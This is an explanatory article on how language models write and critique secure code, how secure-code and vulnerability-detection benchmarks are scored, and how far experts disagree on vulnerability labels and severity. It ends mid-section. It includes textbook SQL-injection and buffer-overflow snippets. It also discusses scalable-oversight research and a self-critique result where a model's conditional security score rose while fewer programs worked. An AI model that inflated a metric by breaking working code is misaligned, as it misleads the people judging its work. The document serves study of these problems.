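# Self-critique, secure code and the scoring of vague standards for finding bugs

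## Secure code, self-critique and how results are counted

Secure code generation is the task of getting a language model to write programs that do what the user asked and that an attacker cannot exploit. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2021 test of GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, in which about 40% of 1,689 programs had serious security weaknesses. Models have become much better since then and their code is safer, but it still has security flaws. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models, the latest from August 2026. For the newest flagship model in each family, between 13% and 28% of all programs worked as asked but failed a security test.

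One proposed remedy is self-critique, in which the model writes code, writes down the faults it finds, and then revises the code. Whether this helps depends a good deal on what one accepts as a fault and how one counts the results.

### A flaw that ordinary tests miss

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a program's security in the setting where it runs. Take a web page on which people unsubscribe from a newsletter by typing in their email address. The program behind the page has to delete that address from a database, and it does so by sending the database a command in a language called SQL. Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, include a task of this kind in CodeGuard+, their benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them). There are two common ways to write the central line:

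```
# joining strings
db.execute("DELETE FROM users WHERE email = '" + email + "'")

# using a parameter
db.execute("DELETE FROM users WHERE email = ?", (email,))
```

The first line pastes the visitor's text into the command, so the database receives both as a single string with nothing to separate them. A visitor who types SQL instead of an address can therefore change what the command does. Programmers call this SQL injection. The second line sends the command with a placeholder and passes the address separately, so the database treats whatever the visitor types as a value to look up, never as part of the command.

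A functional test checks whether a program does what the user asked. For this task, Fu and colleagues set up a small test database, run the program and then look up the address. Both versions pass because the test address is ordinary, and the two lines do the same thing for ordinary addresses. A developer who tried the page by hand would see no difference either.

The words "in the setting where it runs" matter here. If the address came from a fixed list that the programmer had typed into the source code, the first line would be bad style, but no stranger could exploit it. (Experts do dispute such cases, as the next section describes.)

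The field uses terms from two public catalogues. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of mistake and gives each a number; SQL injection, for example, is CWE-89. The other catalogue contains CVEs, which are records of specific vulnerabilities in specific products.

One of the two main ways researchers detect vulnerabilities in generated code is with a static analyser, a tool that searches source code for suspicious patterns without running it. The best known is GitHub's CodeQL. These tools are fast and need few resources, but they check how code is written rather than what it does. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a CodeQL rule for programs that should send visitors only to approved web addresses. The rule caught two insecure ways of checking the address, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged a secure one. Such errors can be large.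 Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a benchmark whose makers found the weakness they were looking for in 18% of Copilot's samples with CodeQL, and in 74% when they read the code themselves.

A security test runs the finished program, tries a known attack on it and observes the outcome. In CWEval, a benchmark by Peng and colleagues, the test might check whether a database's data is still intact, whether the program finishes within a time limit, or whether it reads memory it should not. Every task also comes with at least two reference solutions. One passes the functional tests but fails a security test, which shows that the flaw is real and that functional tests miss it. The other passes all the tests, which shows that a program can avoid the flaw and still work.

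Attacking a program gives much better evidence than a pattern match. A successful attack proves that the program is insecure, though a failed one doesn't rule out that another would succeed. When Santos de Moura and colleagues call a program secure, they mean only that it passed the tests aimed at it.

### Draft, critique, revision

A model may be able to catch its own security mistakes, because it can usually answer questions correctly about the rules its code breaks. For *SoK*, a survey that includes new experiments, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 6,382 questions about published secure-coding rules, such as the rule to use parameters in database queries. All four systems they tested averaged above 86% on every catalogue of rules. Yet one of the four, the open model Qwen2.5-14B, produced code that was both working and secure on only 41% of CWEval's tasks. If the model can recall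 the rules but fails to apply them while writing code, reviewing the code for security might lead it to apply them.

The standard method for self-critique was developed for a different problem. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic wanted to train a chatbot to avoid harmful answers without paying people to label harmful answers. They started with a model they had trained only to be helpful and gave it requests designed to draw out bad behaviour. In their example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model's draft names an app for the job. The researchers then instruct the model to identify ways in which the draft is harmful, unethical or illegal. The model writes that the draft is harmful because it invades the neighbour's privacy, and that it is possibly illegal. The researchers then ask for a rewrite that removes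 the harmful content, and the model's revision advises against breaking into the wifi.

The instructions came from 16 written principles, the "constitution" of the title, and each round used one chosen at random. A revised answer has the same form as a draft, so the model can criticise and revise it again. Bai and colleagues ran four rounds on each of about 183,000 prompts.

One can stop here and use the revised answer. The critique is then used once, and it may or may not improve that answer. It doesn't change the model, which will start from the same sort of draft if it gets the same request again.

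The alternative is to feed the results back into the model, and Bai and colleagues did this in two stages. First came fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on chosen examples. They took a model that had not yet had any chatbot training and trained it on the revised answers, together with ordinary helpful ones, so that it would write something like the revision on its first attempt. The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a training procedure scores a model's outputs and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Here the model produced two answers to a request, and a second model picked the better one in light of a principle. Those choices trained a scoring model, and the scores drove the training. (In this second stage the AI feedback is a bare preference between two answers, with no list of faults. Later researchers have also trained models specifically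 to write critiques, and a later section covers them.)

Bai and colleagues tested whether the critique was needed by asking the model to revise without one. Small models did better with the critique, but for large models it made no noticeable difference. When the researchers read critiques from their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, they found that many were inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the drafts. So a better revision is not evidence that the critique identified a real fault, because the model may just have responded to the general push to be more careful. This is a problem for anyone who wants a model to *find* security bugs and not merely write more cautious code.

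The other finding is that with each round of revision, the answers scored higher for harmlessness but lower for helpfulness. The equivalent in programming would be code that becomes harder to attack but does its job less well, and this is the main thing to watch for in the counting below.

### Why alignment researchers study vague standards

"Write secure code" and "report all serious bugs" are vague standards because they do not specify which cases meet them. People who work on AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people want, have long been interested in such tasks. Training works best when somebody can tell good output from bad, and they worry about models whose supervisors cannot judge their work.

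In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed practising on "narrowly superhuman" models, which could do better than their supervisors at a particular task but do not reliably do so. Her suggested experiment became known as sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then judge how well the non-experts did. One of Cotra's examples was programming, with people who cannot code as the supervisors.

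Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simple version. Their participants answered hard multiple-choice questions while chatting with a model that often made mistakes. Some questions came from specialised exams, and others were about long stories that participants had only five minutes to read. The human-model pairs beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points and the unaided humans by up to 36. The study was small, with five participants per task, and the researchers excluded one of the five from each task's results because that person did too well without help to count as a non-expert. They also replaced the expert judges with the answer keys of existing question sets, whereas most real work has no answer key.

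Jan Leike gave the two kinds of task their current names, crisp and fuzzy, in his newsletter *Musings on the Alignment Problem* in November 2024. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe the distinction as a spectrum. At the crisp end, people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with a mathematical proof. At the fuzzy end, there are no clear criteria and reasonable experts may disagree. Bowkis and colleagues consider fuzzy tasks dangerous only when human judgement on them is also systematically wrong. People can easily tell whether a photograph contains a bus, for example, even though nobody can write down the exact criteria.

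Writing secure code falls between crisp and vague tasks. Bowkis and colleagues list writing code for an experiment among their crisp tasks, and whether code works is mostly a crisp question, but whether it is secure is not. An instruction to write secure code doesn't specify an attacker, a setting or a particular flaw, and a reviewer can easily miss something. Still, there is a true answer, and researchers can sometimes find it. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike described the hard case as one where the true answer is "out there somewhere" but supervisors usually have to rely on proxies for it. With a vulnerability, someone can run the attack on an isolated copy of the program and see whether it works.

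That makes secure code useful for studying the wider problem. Researchers can give a model or a grader only the vague instruction, then check its work against attacks it wasn't shown. The security test takes the place of Cotra's experts. It is also safe to run, which isn't true of real-world tests in every field. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the AI Security Institute's alignment team, suggests that a lack of safe feedback from real outcomes may be part of what makes a task fuzzy.

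It is less clear how far lessons from code would carry over to other fuzzy tasks. The post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* objects to treating "hard to verify" as one natural category, and secure code seems to be hard to verify for at least two reasons. Some flaws take a lot of work to confirm, because somebody has to build the attack. Others would remain unclear even with unlimited effort, because people disagree about whether the behaviour is a flaw at all. Security tests help mainly with the first kind.

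### Two ways to count secure programs

Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 60 pass their functional tests, and 30 of those 60 also pass the security tests. The joint pass rate is the share of all programs that pass both kinds of test, here 30 out of 100, or 30%. The conditional security rate is the share of *working* programs that also pass the security tests, here 30 out of 60, or 50%.

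Now the model criticises and revises its code. Afterwards only 40 programs work, and 30 of them are secure.

| | Programs | Working | Working and secure | Joint pass rate | Conditional security rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 100 | 60 | 30 | 30% | 50% |
| After revision | 100 | 40 | 30 | 30% | 75% |

The conditional rate has risen by 25 points, but the user has gained no usable secure programs. The joint rate is the share of programs that work multiplied by the conditional rate, which is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 before the revision and 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 after. The conditional rate can therefore rise just because fewer programs work. Breaking 20 of the insecure programs would be enough to produce these figures.

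The numbers above are invented, but the same pattern appears in real results. When Patir and colleagues had GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, a coding model from OpenAI, criticise and improve its own answers on CWEval, the conditional rate rose from 71% to 96%. However, the share of programs that worked fell from 85% to 60%, and the joint rate fell from 61% to 57%, which was not a statistically significant change. A reader who saw only the conditional rate would think the problem was nearly solved.

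The conditional rate is still useful. Peng and colleagues point out that people easily find and discard broken code, whereas a vulnerability in working code tends to go unnoticed. A developer who discards everything that fails its functional tests wants to know how risky the remaining programs are, and in the invented example the number of insecure programs among them falls from 30 to 10. That drop helps the developer, but it isn't progress in writing secure code, which should be judged by the joint rate.

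Fu and colleagues introduced both measures because earlier studies counted how many of the programs that compiled were secure, whether or not they worked correctly. A program that does nothing scores very well on that measure. Fu and colleagues re-examined a well-known training method for secure code and found that it scored 72% on the old measure, 18 points above the untrained model. Its joint pass rate was 29%, 3 points above the untrained model.

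Published results often carry an extra symbol, *k*, for the number of attempts. If a model writes *n* programs for a task and *s* of them both work and pass the security tests, the chance that a random selection of *k* includes at least one good program is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-s}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and the benchmark's score is the average of this over all tasks. With *k* = 1 it reduces to *s*/*n*, the plain joint pass rate. Larger values give higher scores. Santos de Moura and colleagues report both *k* = 1, which they take to reflect the single answer a developer typically accepts, and *k* = 50, which estimates whether the model can produce a secure solution at all. The second figure says little about everyday safety, since a developer who cannot recognise the secure program among fifty gets no benefit from its being there.

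Finding bugs in existing code requires two other measures. Precision is the share of reported bugs that are real, and recall is the share of real bugs that are reported. If a program contains 12 real bugs and a model reports 10, of which 6 are real, its precision is 60% and its recall is 50%. Either number alone is easy to inflate, because a model can raise its precision by reporting only what it is sure of and its recall by reporting nearly everything. Measuring recall also requires knowing every real bug in the program, and both measures assume that people can agree on which bugs are real.

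## Do experts and datasets agree on what a security bug is?

Measuring precision and recall requires a list of the real bugs. That list is hard to make, partly because reviewers miss bugs and partly because "find the security bugs" leaves open several questions that competent reviewers answer differently.

### Four questions the instruction leaves open

Here is a short function in C, a language in which programmers must make sure that data fits into the memory they have set aside for it:

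```
void show_label(const char *text) {
    char label[32];
    strcpy(label, text);
    draw(label);
}
```

The function copies text into a 32-character space without checking the text's length. A longer text would overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which can crash the program and sometimes lets an attacker take it over. But suppose three places in the program call this function, and all three check the length first.

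Two reviewers can both read the code correctly and still disagree about whether the missing check is a bug. One might report it because the function does something dangerous when it receives a long text. The other might reply that in this program the callers are responsible for checking, and they all do.

Whether an attacker can reach the flaw is a separate question, and today none can. If a programmer later adds a fourth caller that passes the function unchecked text from the internet, the program becomes exploitable even though the function itself hasn't changed.

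Reviewers who agree on both points may still disagree about severity. The overflow might only crash a drawing program that people run on their own computers, but in a server it might give an attacker control of the machine.

These answers all depend on how much code the reviewer may look at and what kind of attacker they assume. A reviewer needs to see more than the function itself to know that its callers check the length, and even the whole program isn't enough if the function belongs to a public library, because many of its callers are in other people's software. If the text comes from a settings file, the answer also depends on whether the attacker can edit that file, and whether the overflow would give someone who can edit it any further abilities.

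*Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) reports much the same case in Juliet, a collection of artificial test programs. Some of Juliet's helper functions write data without the necessary check, but are dangerous only when the calling code passes them particular values. Identical copies of these functions are labelled vulnerable in some places and not vulnerable in others.

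### How often the labels are wrong

Most large datasets of real vulnerabilities come from the history of open-source projects. Dataset makers look for a commit (a recorded set of changes to the code) that fixed a security flaw, then label the earlier version of every function it changed as vulnerable. But programmers often change other things in the same commit, so this method can label harmless functions as vulnerable.

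*VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives an example from the compression software zstd. One security fix changed four functions, and BigVul, a widely used dataset, labels all four as vulnerable. Only one had the flaw, a missing check on the size of an output buffer. The fix only added debugging messages to the other three. The public record also misdescribed the flaw as a timing error.

Several groups have checked how common such mistakes are. Croft and colleagues drew 70 functions labelled vulnerable from each of four datasets. Two of the researchers read each fix and judged whether the function was relevant to the reported flaw, without asking whether anyone could exploit it. When they were unsure, for example about whether a function that calls vulnerable code is itself vulnerable, they provisionally counted the label as correct.

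In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) examined 100 functions from each of three datasets, which took two researchers more than 150 hours. They accepted a label only if the function was the source of the flaw, so a function that only called the faulty one did not count. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) had three people vote on 50 functions per dataset, and also rejected labels where the flaw was spread over several functions and no single one could be called vulnerable.

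Zhang and Chen used an AI agent, Claude Opus 5.0, to check all 35,849 "vulnerable" labels in three datasets. The agent rebuilt the old version of each program, wrote inputs meant to trigger the flaw, and ran the same inputs on the fixed version. It confirmed 57% of the labels, rejected 19%, and could not decide on 22%. It never got a usable test for the remaining 1.5% or so.

The table gives the share of "vulnerable" labels that each group accepted. Ding and colleagues took their figures for BigVul and DiverseVul from an earlier audit whose method they followed. PrimeVul is their own dataset, and it has two figures because they chose its labels in two ways.

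| Dataset | Croft and colleagues | Risse and colleagues | Ding and colleagues | Zhang and Chen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 80% | 47% | 24% | not tested |
| BigVul | 54% | 39% | 25% | 40% |
| DiverseVul | not tested | 65% | 60% | 56% |
| PrimeVul | not tested | not tested | 86% and 92% | 92% |

The most striking row is Devign's, where three groups of specialists checked samples from the same dataset and found 80%, 47% and 24% of the labels correct. The samples were small, but chance can't explain a gap that wide. Much of it probably comes from the groups' rules, since each group required a closer connection between the function and the flaw than the one before.

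Experts who work to the same rule agree better, though far from perfectly. Risse and colleagues' two researchers gave the same verdict on 82% of functions before discussing them. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. With chance agreement of about 50%, kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64. Croft and colleagues' two raters had a similar kappa, 0.63. Agreement was lower between the teams. Zhang and Chen compared both teams' verdicts on 70 BigVul functions and found 77% agreement, a kappa of 0.55, even though each team had already discussed its internal disagreements.

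Their agent agreed with Risse and colleagues about as well as the two human teams agreed with each other. It disagreed with them on 21 BigVul functions, and in 17 of these the agent had confirmed a defect in a function that Risse's team called secure. For seven of the 17, Risse's team had traced the reported vulnerability to a different function in the same fix, and for the other ten they thought the commit wasn't a security fix. Both sides could be right, because a function can have a real defect that isn't the vulnerability on record.

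### Judging a function without its surroundings

Even when a label is correct, the code given to the detector may not be enough to work it out. Risse and colleagues surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection, published between 2020 and 2024, and found that in 88% of them the detector is given one function and must decide whether it is vulnerable.

After discarding the wrong labels in their sample, the two researchers had 151 functions that really were vulnerable. For all 151, they concluded that a reader could not establish this from the function alone, and they agreed on this question 98% of the time. One function, from Google's TensorFlow library, divides by a value that the calling code supplies, and the program crashes if that value is zero. Nobody can tell from the function whether it ever receives a zero, because every caller might rule that out beforehand.

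In the reverse test, the researchers took 90 functions labelled secure and tried to invent a surrounding program that would make each one vulnerable. They succeeded for 82. This is easy to do, since a careless enough caller can make almost any function dangerous. A reviewer who sees only the function can also make a sensible guess about how people are likely to use it. Still, the exercise shows that a yes-or-no label on an isolated function depends on assumptions about the rest of the program.

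Detectors may score well by using word frequencies, even when a function doesn't contain enough information to show whether it is vulnerable. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on how often each word appeared in a function. On BigVul, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are, was 86%, against 96% for the best published detector. It scored 62% against 68% on Devign, but only 11% against 48% on DiverseVul. These results don't prove that the published detectors relied on vocabulary, but they do mean that a high score on BigVul is weak evidence that a detector can tell whether code is secure.

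### Detection scores on cleaner data

Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to remove several of these problems. They merged four datasets and deleted duplicates. They kept a function's "vulnerable" label only if the fix changed no other function, or if the official description of the vulnerability pointed to it. They also split the data by date, so that models trained on older code and were tested on newer code.

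The scores collapsed. StarCoder2, a model with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 score of 68% when trained and tested on BigVul. The same trained model scored 3% on PrimeVul, and training it on PrimeVul instead only raised the score to 18%. These models are now very old, and the comparison changes too many things at once to show how much the labels mattered. Zhang and Chen came closer to isolating the labels by leaving trained detectors as they were and scoring them again on corrected data. The precision of LineVul, a well-known detector, fell from 91% to 47% on BigVul. (They also dropped the undecided cases, so the test set was not quite the same.)

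PrimeVul also includes a harder test, in which each vulnerable function is paired with its repaired version. A model gets credit for a pair only if it flags the first and clears the second, so flipping a coin for each function would get 25% of pairs right. GPT-4 got 13% in 2024, according to *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026), which collects such results. A detector that flags nearly everything gets few pairs right, but flagging every function in a set that is half vulnerable gives an F1 score of 67%. On JitVul, another paired benchmark, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 66% while getting only 1% of pairs right.

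More recent systems do better. Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues (2026), in *SBVUL*, gave models tools to search the whole code repository, which deals with part of the context problem. One agent proposed dangerous statements, and a second agent tried to confirm or rule out each of them. With Claude Opus 5.5, the system got 42% of 200 PrimeVul pairs right. The best earlier result that they compare it with was 34%, on the full set of 435 pairs. (Another system reported 64%, but Pinzger and colleagues point out that it had drawn up its description of correct behaviour from the repaired code and the vulnerability report.)

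Opus 5.5 flagged 94% of the vulnerable functions, and in 73% it identified a dangerous statement and gave an explanation that a second model accepted. But it also flagged 54% of the repaired versions.

Some of those flags may not have been mistakes, because a repaired function can contain other flaws. Pinzger and colleagues therefore scored the same output under a more lenient rule. A flag on a repaired function counted as an error only if the explanation pointed to the flaw that the programmers had fixed. For the vulnerable version, any accepted explanation was enough, whichever line it named. The share of correct pairs rose from 42% to 75.5%. How well the system did depends on how many of its other reports describe real bugs, and this can't be determined from the dataset.

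Deciding whether a report matches a known flaw involves similar choices. *ChainVul* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of test that benchmarks use: whether the detector reports a flaw, whether it gives the right location, whether it names the right category, and whether its reasoning is right. The right location can itself be ambiguous. In 56% of the functions that Pinzger and colleagues studied, the repair changed none of the dangerous statements, typically because the programmers had added a check in front of them. A benchmark that uses the changed lines as the correct location would mark down a detector that pointed to the dangerous statement.

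### What a few wrong labels do to a score

Vulnerable functions are rare in real code, so a detector's precision is very sensitive to false alarms and labelling errors. If 10 of 1,000 functions are vulnerable, a detector that finds 90% of the vulnerable ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others will find 9 real bugs and raise about 50 false alarms. Its precision is 9 out of 59, or about 15%.

In general, if a share *b* of functions is vulnerable, and the detector has recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*, then

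$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

The same detector would have a precision of 95% on a benchmark where half the functions are vulnerable, but only because there would be fewer harmless functions for it to flag by mistake. Ding and colleagues therefore prefer to hold the false-alarm rate very low, such as at 0.5%, and report how many vulnerabilities a detector then misses. The models they fine-tuned on PrimeVul missed about 90%.

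Suppose five of the 1,000 labels are wrong. In one case, five of the nine "real" bugs the detector found are harmless functions that a programmer edited during a security fix. In another, five of the 50 "false alarms" are real bugs that nobody had recorded.

| | Real bugs | Real bugs found | Functions flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels correct | 10 | 9 | 59 | 15% | 90% |
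| Five recorded bugs are harmless | 5 | 4 | 59 | 7% | 80% |
| Five false alarms are real bugs | 15 | 14 | 59 | 24% | 93% |

Although the detector flags the same 59 functions each time, wrong labels on 0.5% of the functions can put its precision anywhere from 7% to 24%. The audits suggest that the error rate among "vulnerable" labels can easily be this high. Much less is known about unrecorded bugs, because Croft and colleagues, like Zhang and Chen, checked only functions labelled vulnerable, and nobody can prove that a function has no flaws.

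Pinzger and colleagues did the same calculation for their own system. If 3% of functions were vulnerable, roughly the share in PrimeVul, its precision would be about 5%, so a developer would have to read about 20 flagged functions to find one vulnerable one. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for ordinary code, because the 54% false-alarm rate comes from repaired versions of vulnerable functions, and most functions look much less suspicious.

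### How much people disagree about severity

Organisations usually rate vulnerabilities with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An assessor answers eight multiple-choice questions, such as where an attack can come from and what damage it does, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Each score is rated none, low, medium, high or critical. Companies use these ratings to decide what to fix first.

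In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to rate four vulnerabilities each, from a set of eight. One was stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker leaves a malicious script on a website and it runs in the browser of anyone who opens the page. Part of a CVSS rating is whether the attack needs some action by a user other than the attacker. Under the official guidance, this one does, since the victim has to visit the page. Only 58% of participants gave that answer, and the statistical measure of agreement was close to zero.

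Participants did no better on whether an attack affects anything beyond the vulnerable component. For each of the five flaws where the researchers examined this question, about 60% said no and 40% yes.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of their original vulnerabilities again, and 68% of them put at least one in a different severity band. So some of the disagreement arises because the same person often rates the same description differently, rather than because people hold different views. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to how often participants followed the official guidance. Consulting the guidance while rating did help, but about 30% had never read it.

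The researchers deliberately picked questions that experts had described as troublesome, so these results probably overstate the disagreement on CVSS as a whole. But the flaws were of common types, including the top three in a widely used 2022 ranking of dangerous weaknesses.

Some participants doubted that one of the items was a vulnerability, and this disagreement showed up in the severity ratings. The item was a website that hadn't set HTTPOnly, a flag that makes one type of attack harder. A missing flag doesn't let anyone in, but it removes a layer of protection if the site has another flaw. About 7% of participants rated the item's severity as "none", and one of them explained that it was a missing safeguard, not a vulnerability. The other participants' ratings varied more than they did for any other item.

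The results matter for testing a model's severity ratings, because people also assign the reference ratings. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) describes a flaw that Huntr, a bug-reporting platform, scored at 8.1 (high) and the US National Vulnerability Database scored at 3.5 (low). No benchmark records how far independent assessors differ on the same report, so if a model matches the official rating half the time, nobody can say how many of the mismatches are the model's errors.

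### What human reviewers miss

People also overlook bugs that they would readily accept as real. Researchers can measure this by planting flaws in a program and counting how many of them reviewers find, which avoids most arguments about labels. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues, 2013) did this with a web application. That experiment and later studies of real code reviews suggest that developers notice some security problems, such as cross-site scripting, but that code review is not very effective at catching security problems overall.

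Lack of knowledge is only part of the reason. In a later experiment, many developers who had missed a common vulnerability during a review found it after being told it was there. This resembles the gap described earlier between what models know about security rules and the code they write. The result also means a single expert's list of bugs makes a poor answer key, because a model could lose marks for reporting a bug the expert missed.

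### Which disagreements a demonstration can settle

The disagreement may, however, be concentrated in certain kinds of flaw. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (2026) audited the types that the National Vulnerability Database assigns to flaws. The audit's own label exactly matched the database's for 66% of flaws in PHP, a language for websites, where most flaws belong to familiar types with standard descriptions. The labels matched for 43% of flaws in C and C++ and 32% in Rust, a newer language whose recorded flaws often sit on the border between categories. When the audit allowed for ambiguous cases, the rates rose to 85%, 82% and 70%, respectively. Many of the mismatches in C and C++ were about details, such as whether a program read or wrote outside its memory, that would hardly matter to someone who just wants to fix the bug.

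Experts also agree more when the question is narrower and the flaw is already documented. For *DREA* (2026), two security researchers judged whether a model's explanation matched a documented flaw. They agreed in 92% of cases, with a kappa of 0.84, well above the 0.64 that Risse and colleagues reached on whether a function was the source of a vulnerability. Even so, *VulInstruct* (2025) reports that human evaluators and a model grader disagreed on 9 of 50 such cases. In some of them, the programmers had made the repair in a distant part of the code and nobody had supplied a working demonstration, so even experts struggled to locate the flaw exactly.

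There is much less to argue about when someone has demonstrated the bug. In the zstd case, Zhang and Chen's agent ran the same input on both versions. The old version wrote one byte past the end of its buffer, and the repaired version stopped with an error message. Anyone who doubts the result can rerun the test. Two of the study's authors reviewed a sample of the agent's cases without seeing its decisions, and they supported at least 90% of its confirmations in each dataset. The whole audit cost about $60,000, or less than two dollars per label, so researchers can now afford to audit entire datasets this way.

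Demonstrations work best for memory errors, because a tool can detect when a program touches memory it shouldn't. They are harder to use for permission flaws. To show that a user saw a file they shouldn't have, you need to know who was allowed to see it, and specifications often leave that out. A failed attack also proves little, which is why Zhang and Chen left so many labels undecided and did not reject a label just because the agent had failed to trigger the flaw.

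They also caution that a confirmed label means the function has a defect, but an attacker may not be able to reach it. For example, anyone can make `show_label`, the function at the start of this section, overflow by calling it directly with a long text. This would prove that the function is fragile. To prove that the program is vulnerable, someone would have to get a long text past one of the three callers, and for now nobody can. Two reviewers could agree on these facts and still disagree about whether to report the missing check, so the instruction would have to specify whether to report flaws that no current caller can trigger.

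## Benchmarks that score short pieces of code

Designers of code-generation benchmarks avoid some of these disputes by choosing a type of weakness in advance. They write a small task that a careless programmer would get wrong in that way and give it to a model. The grader then only has to decide whether the answer contains that weakness. Designers still have to choose how to detect it and whether to check that the code works, and these choices can change a score by far more than switching to a better model would.

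### Scoring with a static analyser

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), an early example of this design, found that about 40% of the programs GitHub Copilot completed were insecure. The researchers wrote 89 unfinished programs, many of them based on that year's list of the 25 most dangerous types of weakness. None of the unfinished programs contained the weakness, so it could only come from Copilot's completion. The researchers requested up to 25 completions of each program, discarded those with serious syntax errors, and checked the rest with CodeQL where it had a suitable rule and by reading the code where it didn't.

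They searched each program only for the weakness that its task was about, which can miss many others. One of their examples is a few lines of C that prompt the user for the number of items in a shopping list and then reserve memory for them. The code never checks the number, so a user can make the program reserve an enormous amount of memory, and a negative number causes a separate arithmetic error. The researchers matched these few lines to five entries in the CWE catalogue.

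Pearce and colleagues also did not test whether the programs did what the programmer wanted, or whether anyone could exploit the weaknesses. They chose situations where mistakes were likely, so the 40% is not an estimate of how much of Copilot's everyday output was insecure. None of the benchmarks in this section measures how often AI-written code is insecure in general, although people often quote their results as if they did.

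CyberSecEval, which Meta released in 2023, automated more of the process. Its test cases come from vulnerable code collected automatically from open-source projects. The prompt is either the lines that came before the vulnerable part or another model's summary of the function, and a static analyser built for the benchmark checks the code that the tested model writes.

This produces many tasks with little effort, but Peng and colleagues found serious problems with them. The summaries are often vague, and the code samples are fragments with syntax errors and missing dependencies, which the analyser has trouble reading. When they ran the analyser on the benchmark's 1,916 original vulnerable samples, it flagged only 562. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a better figure, 79% recall against human labels. The fragments also make functional testing very difficult, and CyberSecEval doesn't attempt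 it.

### Scoring by attacking the code

CWEval, by Peng and colleagues, replaces the analyser with security tests. It has 119 tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, covering 31 CWEs. In each task, the model gets the first line of a function and a comment describing what the function should do, and writes the rest.

Peng and colleagues required each task to make clear that something risky is involved, for instance by stating that a web address comes from a user. This partly settles what attacker to assume, since a model could otherwise reasonably trust the address. The task must not hint at security, even through a variable name with "safe" in it, because the benchmark is meant to represent users who don't think about security. Tasks also have to be easy, because if a model fails an easy functional test after security training, the training probably damaged its ordinary coding ability.

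Security tests can't rule out attacks they don't cover. CWEval also has only one or two tasks for several CWEs, which makes its results for a single CWE unreliable. The tasks have been public since January 2025, so newer models may have seen them in training. Santos de Moura and colleagues acknowledge that this could exaggerate the improvement over time, though it can't explain the weaknesses that persist.

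Their October 2026 study is the largest recent use of CWEval, with 380,800 programs. They focus on the share of all programs that work but fail a security test. For OpenAI's flagship models, this share fell from about 30% with GPT-4o in 2024 to 10% with GPT-5 in 2025, but rose to 13% with GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. For Google's, it changed little, from about 31% with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 28% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

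Gemini 3.1 Pro is considerably better than Gemini 1.5 Pro at writing secure code, though the Google result sounds like a failure to improve, partly because of the measure. Gemini 1.5 Pro's programs worked 69% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 94%. The share of all programs that were both working and secure rose from about 38% to 66%, and the share of working programs that were secure rose from about 55% to 70%. The number of working programs with a flaw stayed about the same because the newer model wrote many more working programs.

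Newer models can also reintroduce a weakness. On tasks about using up a computer's resources, the newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek did worse than earlier ones. The earlier models' code searched for the user's text literally, while the newer models' code treated it as a regular expression, a more powerful kind of search pattern, which lets an attacker supply a pattern that takes a very long time to process. The newer code is arguably more sophisticated, and a functional test wouldn't reveal the problem.

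### Earlier methods under stricter scoring

Researchers had meanwhile published several methods for making models write more secure code, usually with impressive results. They typically checked security with CodeQL on one set of tasks and ran functional tests on another. Dai, Xu and Tao applied both checks to the same programs in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (2025), which appeared at a 2026 conference as *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*. They added two more static analysers, Bearer and Bandit, and counted a program as secure only if none of the three raised a warning.

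They tested four methods. SVEN and SafeCoder fine-tune the model on secure and insecure code. CodeGuard+, a method by Fu and colleagues with the same name as their benchmark, steers the model towards secure output as it generates code. PromSec scans the finished code with an analyser, uses a second model to repair any flaws, and turns the repaired code into a better prompt for the next attempt.

Only PromSec could also run on commercial models, because the other methods need access to a model's internals. The table shows its results on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks.

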